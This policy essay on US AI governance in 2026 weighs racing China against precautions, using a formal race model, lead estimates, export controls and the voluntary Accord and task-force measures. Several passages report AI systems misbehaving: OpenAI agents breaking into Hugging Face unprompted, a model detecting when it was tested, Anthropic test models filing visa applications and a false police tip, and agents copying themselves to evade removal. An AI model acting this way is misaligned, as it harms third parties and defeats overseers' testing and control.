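Researchers could gather much of this evidence in 2027, if the companies let them. But nobody can test the most extreme danger, that a system would escape for good, by letting it happen, and the first clear proof would come too late to be useful. For people who want precautions now, this is the decisive argument. A sceptic can fairly reply that the same reasoning would justify any precaution against any imagined catastrophe, however burdensome. That reply is weakened by the early steps towards the danger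 that have been on record since July 2026. How much precaution those steps justify depends on what would be lost by taking it, and Trump and his officials are mainly concerned about losing America's lead over China.

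## Whether being ahead makes a country safer

Trump's officials want to keep that lead because they think being ahead is itself a safeguard. Jay Clayton, for example, said being first would help America address AI's risks. A leading country could use its extra months to do safety work, set terms for other countries, or keep the most capable systems away from a hostile government. But only the safety work makes the leader's own AI less likely to get out of control, and a country can lead for years without doing much safety work.

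### What a lead can buy

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a good example of a useful lead. The model can find weaknesses in software and link them into an attack without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to selected partners instead of releasing it to everyone, which in effect gave defenders a head start. That month the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Amodei later wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

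Anthropic argued that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. This is the best reason to race. Drexel (2026) makes the same point about the atomic bomb in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, arguing that the American wartime project was indispensable because it would have been catastrophic for an adversary to get the bomb first.

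Supporters of racing add that a lost lead may be hard to recover. More computing power lets a company run more experiments, which lead to better methods, and the best models help to build the next ones. A country that gave up six months might see the gap widen afterwards. Anthropic also expects Chinese developers to be less careful. It cited an independent assessment which found that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models did.

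A lead might also give a government bargaining power. Anthropic thinks talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed when America is well ahead. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead partly for this reason. Trump drew the opposite conclusion after Xi's visit in September. He said China wanted to stop American progress because America was so far ahead, and that whoever is ahead does not open up access to their work, according to Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*. If he holds to that, even a long lead will give America little bargaining power.

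### Where a lead gives no protection

Drexel doubts that either country can keep a decisive lead. America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and he thinks diplomacy over nuclear weapons did more to win the Cold War than nuclear superiority did. Having the most advanced AI also does not keep a rival's weaker systems out of the country. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already widely use freely downloadable Chinese models. It compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked.

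Losing control of AI is a bigger problem, because a system that escapes is dangerous whoever built it. America's lead over China did not prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes it harder for a developer to do safety work along the way, even if it wins. In the paper's simple model, a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays below the level it knows how to handle. Racing gives researchers less time with models at each level of capability, so they have learned less about safety when the next level arrives than they would have if development were slower. Supporters of racing can reply that better models also speed up safety research, but this helps only if researchers have enough time with those models before more capable ones replace them.

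### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

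Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that can see each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader works at safety level *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Winning like that is worth almost *s* − *D* to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The follower gains by undercutting if

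*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

To stay in front, the leader has to keep its safety level at or below *D*/*e*, and the chance of disaster is then 1 − *D*/*e*. If *D* is at least as large as *e*, the leader can take every precaution and still win, so the chance of disaster is zero.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, numbers chosen only for illustration, the follower could beat a leader that took every precaution by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.8 to the follower, and losing would be worth 0.2. The leader would then cut its own safety to get back in front, and the two would keep cutting until the leader's safety reached 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To win from there, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.05, which would be worth no more to it than losing (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05), so it would stop. The chance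 of disaster would then be 75 per cent. It would be 50 per cent if the lead were doubled to 0.4 or the enmity were halved to 0.4.

This partly supports the leadership argument, because a longer lead makes a disaster less likely. But it does so only because the leader in the model uses all of its spare lead to take precautions. If the leader doubled its lead and stayed at a safety level of 0.25, the chance of disaster would still be 75 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the leader wants to be careful whenever its lead allows, but a leader who thought the danger was a hoax would have no reason to be careful.

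The model supports the case for international agreement at least as much as the case for staying ahead, since reducing enmity works as well as extending the lead. But if both governments fully believed Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins", enmity in the model would rise to 1, and a lead of 0.2 would leave an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

Both teams would also gain from a reliable agreement to take every precaution. The leader's expected value would rise from 0.25 to 1 and the follower's from 0.05 to 0.2. The follower would gain despite still losing the race, because the winner would be safe.

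The most surprising result of Armstrong and colleagues' model is that more information about the teams' capabilities can make disaster more likely. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is again 0.8, the average chance of disaster is about 38 per cent when two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, and 59 per cent when both teams know both capabilities. The risk rises because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Published rankings of American and Chinese models could therefore make the race more dangerous, although the result does not apply to inspections of a rival's precautions.

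### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues model the race as a single contest with one winner, in which nobody negotiates, regulates or learns from small accidents. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that they also assume a disaster is equally bad for every team. That paper adds to the model a promise by AI companies to share very large profits, which would make losing the race less bad and so reduce the reason to neglect safety.

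*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds. Safe developers spend more and move more slowly, while unsafe ones move faster but may suffer a setback that harms only themselves. The risk of a setback partly deters recklessness, so there is less need for outsiders to prevent it. The assumption that only the reckless developer is harmed fits a company whose faulty product drives away its customers. For an AI system that escapes onto the internet, it is more realistic to assume a shared disaster.

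The model also leaves out sabotage. A government that expected to lose the race for good might attack its rival's data centres, or threaten to. The threat could deter the leading country from sprinting, much as the fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attack, but it could also persuade that country to hide its work and hurry. Racing already encourages secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder. The same paper warns that officials might tolerate a 10 per cent or higher chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

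Fear of a disaster can also encourage restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Leaders would first have to believe in the danger, so Trump's posts about a hoax matter more here than his posts about China.

### How far ahead the United States is

In September 2026, Trump said America led China by about a year, "which is, you know, considered a lot", according to ABP Live's *‘AI Could Kill Us...’*. Later that month he said the lead was "maybe a year, even a year and a half", according to Fakti.bg's *US and China enter new phase of AI battle*. Most other estimates are shorter.

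The research organisation Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed the gap holding steady. Stenlund (2026), in *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, reported that in July AISI put the gap at about four months in some cases, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 3 to 12 months, according to the Chinese site Huxiu.

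People close to Trump have also given smaller estimates of America's lead than he has. After Trump said in January that America was leading "by a lot", PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?* noted that David Sacks had put the lead at three to six months the previous June. Jensen Huang, who wanted to sell chips to China, had said that China was "nanoseconds" behind.

Some of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap between Chinese and American models. New models arrive every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American model's score exactly. Analysts can compare it with the American model scoring just above or just below it, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the curves because the other two methods overstate or understate the gap.

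Epoch AI also dates models by their public release, and American companies often use their best models internally for months before that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead for this reason. That gives about nine months, a reasonable central estimate for late 2026. Trump's figure of a year is plausible, but his figure of a year and a half is longer than the largest gap Epoch AI has found.

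The gap also varies by skill. CAISI found that V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was well behind in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. But ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to America in coding by AI agents. Coding skill matters for loss of control because an agent that writes software well can help build its successor or break into other systems.

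### Months of lead and months of safety work

In the race model, a lead of 1 equals everything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Converting a lead between the United States and China from months to this scale requires an estimate of how long full precautions would take. If they took a year, a seven-month lead would equal 7/12, or about 0.58. If they took three years, it would equal only about 0.19. The resulting percentages in the table assume an enmity of 0.8 and are illustrations, not forecasts.

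| American lead | Chance of disaster if full precautions take one year | Chance of disaster if they take three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 27% | 76% |
| 12 months (Trump's lower figure) | 0% | 58% |
| 18 months (Trump's higher figure) | 0% | 38% |

How long it takes to make AI safe matters at least as much as how long the lead is. Amodei and the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, disagree about how long that is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland (2026) concludes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that America's lead is nowhere near long enough and that the country probably needs an agreement with China.

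Even a long national lead may not give any single company time to be careful. In the race model, caution depends on the distance to the nearest rival, and for Anthropic or OpenAI that rival is another American company a few months behind at most. More competitors also increase the risk of disaster. Under the same assumptions as before, adding a third team raises the average chance from 59 to 69 per cent when everyone can see everyone's capabilities.

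*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI wrote into its policy that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. After the delay, Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and OpenAI released it even though the testers had said they could not establish whether it was safe.

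A rule that bound every American developer would remove much of this pressure, and companies could then use some of the country's lead over China for safety work. This is the best argument for pursuing both regulation and a lead.

### Keeping the lead with export controls

The United States limits China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. Speaking for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that this access was the most important factor within America's control that could let China close the gap. Chinese executives say much the same, and Anthropic quotes one at a large cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

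The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, has tried to estimate the effect in months. ChinaTalk reports that the institute found the leading American laboratories had about 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese counterparts, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power, that should give America a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks Chinese companies make up about half of this lead through distillation, or training on the outputs of American models.

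ChinaTalk argues that distillation is only part of what it calls "drafting", a term from cycling, where one rider saves energy by riding behind another. Chinese laboratories can also copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, buy training materials months later at a fraction of the price, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The House Homeland Security Committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models.

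American companies have started to make distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures, such as hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk notes that resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and that hiding the reasoning matters less in coding, where a distiller can see what the model does and check whether the program runs. These measures and the chip limits could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

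Trump's record on chips has been inconsistent. On 13 January 2026 he told CBS that America was leading "by a tremendous amount". The same day, his administration allowed Nvidia to sell China its second most powerful AI chips, as PolitiFact reported. In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. If the lead is the country's main protection, selling those chips weakened that protection more directly than a requirement to report incidents would.

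Export controls can also raise enmity. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how America's early concern about anyone misusing AI became an effort to slow China in particular, and says the resulting race has no winners. In the race model, if controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.25 but also raised enmity from 0.8 to 1, the chance of disaster would stay at 75 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but China's leaders distrusted America before the chip limits, so the controls probably add more to the lead than to enmity. They are also one of the few ways to lengthen a lead without developing AI faster.

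### Whether rules would lose the race

Trump said in August that he wanted regulation that let American companies continue to lead, not rules that would "stifle" the industry, according to Gulf News' *'Digital oil'*. Whether America would keep its lead under regulation depends on how much the rules slow development, which forecasters have begun to estimate.

Anthropic's six-week delay is the mildest case. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low, but even a week's delay would use up only about 3 per cent of a seven-month lead. A delay that short would also do very little for safety, beyond what the staff Anthropic moved to safety work can achieve.

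The waiting periods Amodei wants before a company uses a new model for AI research would have a larger effect. Lifland's group expects waits of 60 to 90 days to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and estimates a delay of 126 days for superintelligence, or 37 days if companies waited 14 days each time. The delays are modest because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on the same forecasting model of how AI progress will accelerate, so neither independently confirms the other.

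If China did not slow down at all, a delay of 126 days would use up more than half of a seven-month lead, or about a third of Trump's figure of one year, so it is reasonable to fear that strong rules would shrink the lead. But China would probably slow down too, because its companies would have less American progress to copy. ChinaTalk examined two kinds of slowdown and found that neither would be likely to put China ahead.

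One option is for the government to limit how much computing power companies may use to develop AI, or how far they may automate their research. This would shrink the country's lead, but by less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough estimate. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American companies could then give up half their computing power and lose about three months of their lead. This assumes that the past relation between computing power and progress will hold, which it may not once AI does most of the research.

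In the other, companies keep building at full speed but test their models for longer before releasing them. If Chinese laboratories gain about six months by learning from released American models, an extra six-month wait would deprive them of six months of new models to learn from. America's lead might stay the same or even grow. Longer testing would therefore sacrifice little of that lead, and it would reduce misuse because fewer people would have access to dangerous models. It would do much less about loss of control, because companies would still use the unreleased models internally.

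Incident reports and outside audits need not slow development much, so the general claim that regulation would make America lose the race is weak. The claim is strongest against a long pause by America alone, which few people in Congress have proposed and Amodei rejects.

His own claim, that a larger lead would give America room to slow down, has a different weakness. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a longer lead before slowing down how long it would have to be. None had a clear answer, and Qian found that they could always point to another Chinese advantage. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that electricity into computing power. People also worry that Chinese researchers are returning home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American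 institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025.

Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. Politicians who believe that a lead would allow for regulation could prevent this by saying how large a lead they would need before accepting it. If a year is enough, America's lead is already large enough by Trump's estimate.

### Checking that both countries hold back

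A lead of less than a year is too short for several years of safety work. If safety work takes that long, China has to slow down as well, and each country has to be able to verify that the other has done so. Lifland's group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. The group's plan for a joint pause of a couple of years includes elaborate ways to prevent cheating, but Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the plan's picture of world leaders cooperating to a fairy tale.

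A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai also discusses a pause in which well-resourced laboratories in several countries would stop at the same time, under effective verification. It notes both the United States and China would have to take part. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for the United Nations to lead verification and to use what arms-control inspectors have learned about rivals who distrust each other.

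Inspectors would find it easiest to count chips, because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make in large numbers. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, which was Sinha's objection to Amodei's speed limit. Bill Gates has warned that international rules for AI could be harder to negotiate than nuclear arms control was, Fakti.bg reported. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists what verification methods are available as an open question. It also suggests steps that need less checking, such as countries showing each other examples of misaligned AI behaviour and sharing safety research. Washington and Beijing could begin these exchanges through their new incident channel.

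The race model gives a rough idea of how reliable inspections would have to be, although Armstrong and colleagues did not make this calculation. Suppose both teams promise to take every precaution, and they go back to racing if inspectors catch the follower cheating. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, keeping the promise is worth 0.2 to the follower. Cheating is worth almost 0.8 if inspectors miss it and 0.05 if they catch it. The follower will keep its promise only if inspectors would catch cheating at least 80 per cent of the time.

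The share of cheating that inspectors need to catch equals the enmity, as long as the lead is smaller than the enmity. If enmity fell to 0.4, inspectors would need to catch only 40 per cent of cheating. Doubling the lead to 0.4 instead would leave the threshold at 80 per cent, because a larger lead reduces both the gain from cheating and the loss from getting caught. A government that builds up its lead before negotiating may therefore find the agreement no easier to enforce.

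## Whether presidential authority, existing law and company promises are enough

Trump has said that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs, but between June and December 2026 his administration asked developers to provide early access to new models, adopt internal controls, allow outside audits and report incidents. Almost all of this is voluntary, and a government that relies on promises has to check them at home as well as abroad. How much these measures protect the public depends on who would notice a broken promise and what they could do about it.

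### Early access to new models

Trump had planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May, with technology executives present. Fortune (2026) reported that he cancelled the event because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. The main change was to how long the government gets with a new model, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and Trump settled on 30.

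The 30 days are counted back from when a developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", not from when it goes on sale. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building falls under the scheme. That decision is made by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. The order also rules out using the scheme to create compulsory licences or permits. Government testers who concluded that a model was dangerous would therefore have no power under the order to delay its release.

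Officials designed the scheme around the release of models, so it does little about a model that a company runs only in its own laboratory. It would probably never have covered the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not intend to release that model. The classified test also measures how well a model can hack, not whether it does what its developer wants. For both reasons, the order is more useful against misuse than against loss of control.

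The Trump administration did move away from its hands-off policy, but more gradually than *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) suggests in describing a fundamental change. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

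Trump's firmest instructions in June were to federal agencies. He told the cybersecurity agency CISA to issue binding directives to protect civilian government networks, and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies would find and fix software flaws together. He also wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get better defensive tools. These defences would limit the damage from an attack whether a criminal or a runaway AI agent carried it out.

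Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the testing scheme. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that on 3 August one of them confirmed the framework was ready but gave no details. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that many details were still confidential four days later. The administration does not appear to have published the framework's text by September.

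Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the NSA published its threshold, a developer could adjust a model to score just below it, and hackers would learn which skills the agency fears most. But outsiders could safely know which companies take part and what happens when a model does badly. Without that information, they can't tell whether a company passed the test or declined to take it.

### What six companies promised

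The White House Accord of 29 September deals with loss of control more directly. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training as well as in use, and stop it from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways.
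2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Trump had promised earlier that day not to support calls for "guardrails". A few hours later he signed a list of guardrails, including a precaution against AI systems doing things their developers never intended.

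The companies carry out all four layers themselves or pay someone else to do so. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. He also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". But PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* noted that the signatories set no penalties and did not promise to publish their audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* added that they named no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore hire a more lenient auditor than the others and still keep its word.

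Experts disagreed about the Accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing" when more capable models would make each failure more serious. Amodei, who had just signed it, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

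Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* found that frontier companies had already promised most of what is in the four layers. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had announced embedded evaluators earlier that month. The Accord may add more for the other signatories. Zuckerberg had lobbied Trump in August against a plan for the industry to regulate itself, but he now called it "a significant positive step" that every major American laboratory had accepted audits, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This was a slight exaggeration, since neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the Accord is addressed to everyone who trains or deploys frontier models, a much larger group than the signatories.

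The companies also agreed to meet regularly and set common standards. The Center for AI Safety thinks this could be the most important part, if it works as the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees a risk, since plaintiffs have already sued several developers for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The firm is probably right about the courts, because although Trump's signature may signal that his Justice Department will not object to the meetings, it does not change antitrust law or stop customers from suing.

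On 3 December officials and the six companies added dates to the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will implement its controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review its compliance.

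The dates improve the Accord because anyone can see whether a company has met them. It is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise of "robust" controls, but easy to check whether it has an auditor on 1 January. However, the deadlines only cover whether teams, contracts and meetings exist, so a company could meet every one while its agents were breaking into somebody's server.

### The Super Intelligence Force

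Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, surprising Congress and most of the industry. Jay Clayton chairs it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

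The Force's four leaders made their first demand before holding a formal meeting. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had processed none of them. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. On 9 October the Force's leaders declared that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, printed the full statement and noted that it named no penalty or means of enforcement.

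Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Its legal basis is unclear. The leaders called reporting a "critical national security obligation" and mentioned Trump's agreement with the companies, but none of the Accord's four layers includes a promise to report incidents to the government. Hindustan Times reported that the Force's charter proposed to examine whether companies should have a legal duty to report breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their safeguards, which implies that no such duty already existed.

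The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027. Wiles can extend the Force's term or hand its work to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, which draws on a copy of the charter obtained by Politico. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, oversee the Accord, and that Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government about incidents. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported that three committees deal with incident reports, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and that David Sacks leads a study of the risks.

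The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last topic is as close as the administration has come to putting loss of control on its official agenda. But the members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Under their charter, they are also to consider the harm that overregulation could do. On 12 November, Michael was still describing progress towards national reporting standards, five weeks after he and his colleagues told companies that reporting was compulsory.

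Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objected that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just good publicity. The Force's report should show which, since the Force can either recommend a legal duty to report incidents or leave things as they are.

### Words and measures compared

| Measure | What the government asks, and of whom | Who checks | What follows a breach |
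|---|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | Developers of models above a secret hacking threshold offer up to 30 days' access | The NSA decides which models qualify, and federal agencies test them | Nothing, since a developer may decline |
| White House Accord (29 September) | Six companies adopt four layers of control | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and its board | No penalty |
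| Reporting demand (9 October) | All AI companies report incidents at once and repair the harm | The Super Intelligence Force, once it has a reporting system | Officials "will not tolerate" it, but have named no penalty |
| Deadlines (3 December) | The same six companies hire auditors and set standards by the end of January | Each company's board, with Clayton and Cairncross following progress | No penalty announced |

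By these measures, Trump has sought technical safeguards rather than relying on leadership alone, but he has done without regulatory ones. His administration asked for more technical safeguards at almost every step, and its requests focused on hacking ability in June, alignment in September and control of models in October. A developer that ignored all four measures would face embarrassment and the president's anger, but no fine or order to stop.

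A national security memorandum that Trump signed in June comes closest to a penalty. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy, and allows exceptions for up to a year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Losing government contracts is a real sanction, but it applies only to companies that sell to the government. Officials could also use it against a company that is too cautious for their purposes.

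### Criminal and regulatory power

Trump would answer that other laws already provide the penalties, and his officials have given some details since he made that claim in September. Clayton expects the FTC or the Justice Department to deal with any wrongdoing. He also thinks consumer protection and product liability laws can address the harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Kupor also points to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can punish listed companies, including Anthropic since November, for misleading investors about their risks.

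In the June order, Trump told prosecutors to prioritise the federal crimes of identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud when people commit them with AI. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, organised criminals and fraudsters, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported. These are sensible measures against misuse.

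Existing criminal laws fit loss of control badly because the crimes depend on what a person knew or intended. Most offences under the federal hacking law require someone to have knowingly or intentionally entered a computer without permission. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's computers without permission, but nobody at OpenAI had asked them to or knew about it. A prosecutor could argue that staff were reckless when they resumed testing after the warnings of late June, but being reckless about what a program might do is not the same as intending a break-in. The News' *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* quotes legal experts who also doubt that hacking and product liability laws will work well against developers, because these laws were not written with AI models in mind. Josh Hawley's bill is meant to fill this gap by making developers liable for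 hacking by their agents.

The FTC has broader powers before any harm occurs. It can demand a company's documents and ask a court to stop an unfair or deceptive practice. It could also make the Accord more enforceable than it looks. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the commission could treat the claim as deception. Ferguson, who heads the commission, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and would know what the companies had promised. But the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception unless the company has also broken a specific rule or an earlier order. It also employs few people who could judge whether a monitoring system works.

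The FBI needs evidence of a crime to get a search warrant, so it normally acts after something has gone wrong. One tool that could help against an escaped AI agent is a court order to remove software from computers remotely. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used one to remove Chinese hackers' software from hundreds of American routers. It could try the same against a swarm of agents that had copied themselves onto hijacked computers, as in the scenario Amodei fears. The method works when investigators can recognise the software, when it stays in place long enough to be removed and when the machines are in the United States. An agent that rewrote its own code or moved abroad would be much harder to remove.

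After an incident, victims can sue for compensation, and so can state governments. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice, according to Tech Policy Press. The threat of such suits gives companies a reason to be careful with their customers, but a weaker reason to protect strangers whose systems an agent might attack, because a stranger first has to find out who was responsible.

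The main limit on existing law is that prosecutors and regulators can punish only what they hear about, and they do not monitor what happens inside AI laboratories. Hugging Face discovered the July attack itself. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that developers have often disclosed other break-ins weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. PYMNTS adds that some organisations never noticed that agents had attacked them.

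Some existing law may also expire. A 2015 act protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with one another and the government. It was due to end in December 2026, while the Force was looking for ways to encourage hospitals, banks and power companies to report attacks.

Agencies can use existing powers to address AI risks in industries they supervise, such as banking. The European Central Bank gave the largest banks in the euro area until 31 October to explain how they would defend themselves against attacks that use AI. It did not need a new law or proof of a crime, because banks must answer their supervisor's questions. No American agency has comparable authority over the developers of frontier models.

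If Trump told OpenAI to shut down a model that was still running on the company's own computers, its executives would probably obey at once, whatever the law required. But the order would help only if someone had already noticed the problem and OpenAI could still shut the model down. Those conditions depend on monitoring and technical control, which a president's authority doesn't provide.

### Pressure on individual companies

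Trump cited his treatment of Anthropic as an example of presidential power. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on what the armed forces could do with Claude, but Amodei refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, giving them up to six months to phase it out. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said he would designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. Several agencies began removing Claude the same day.

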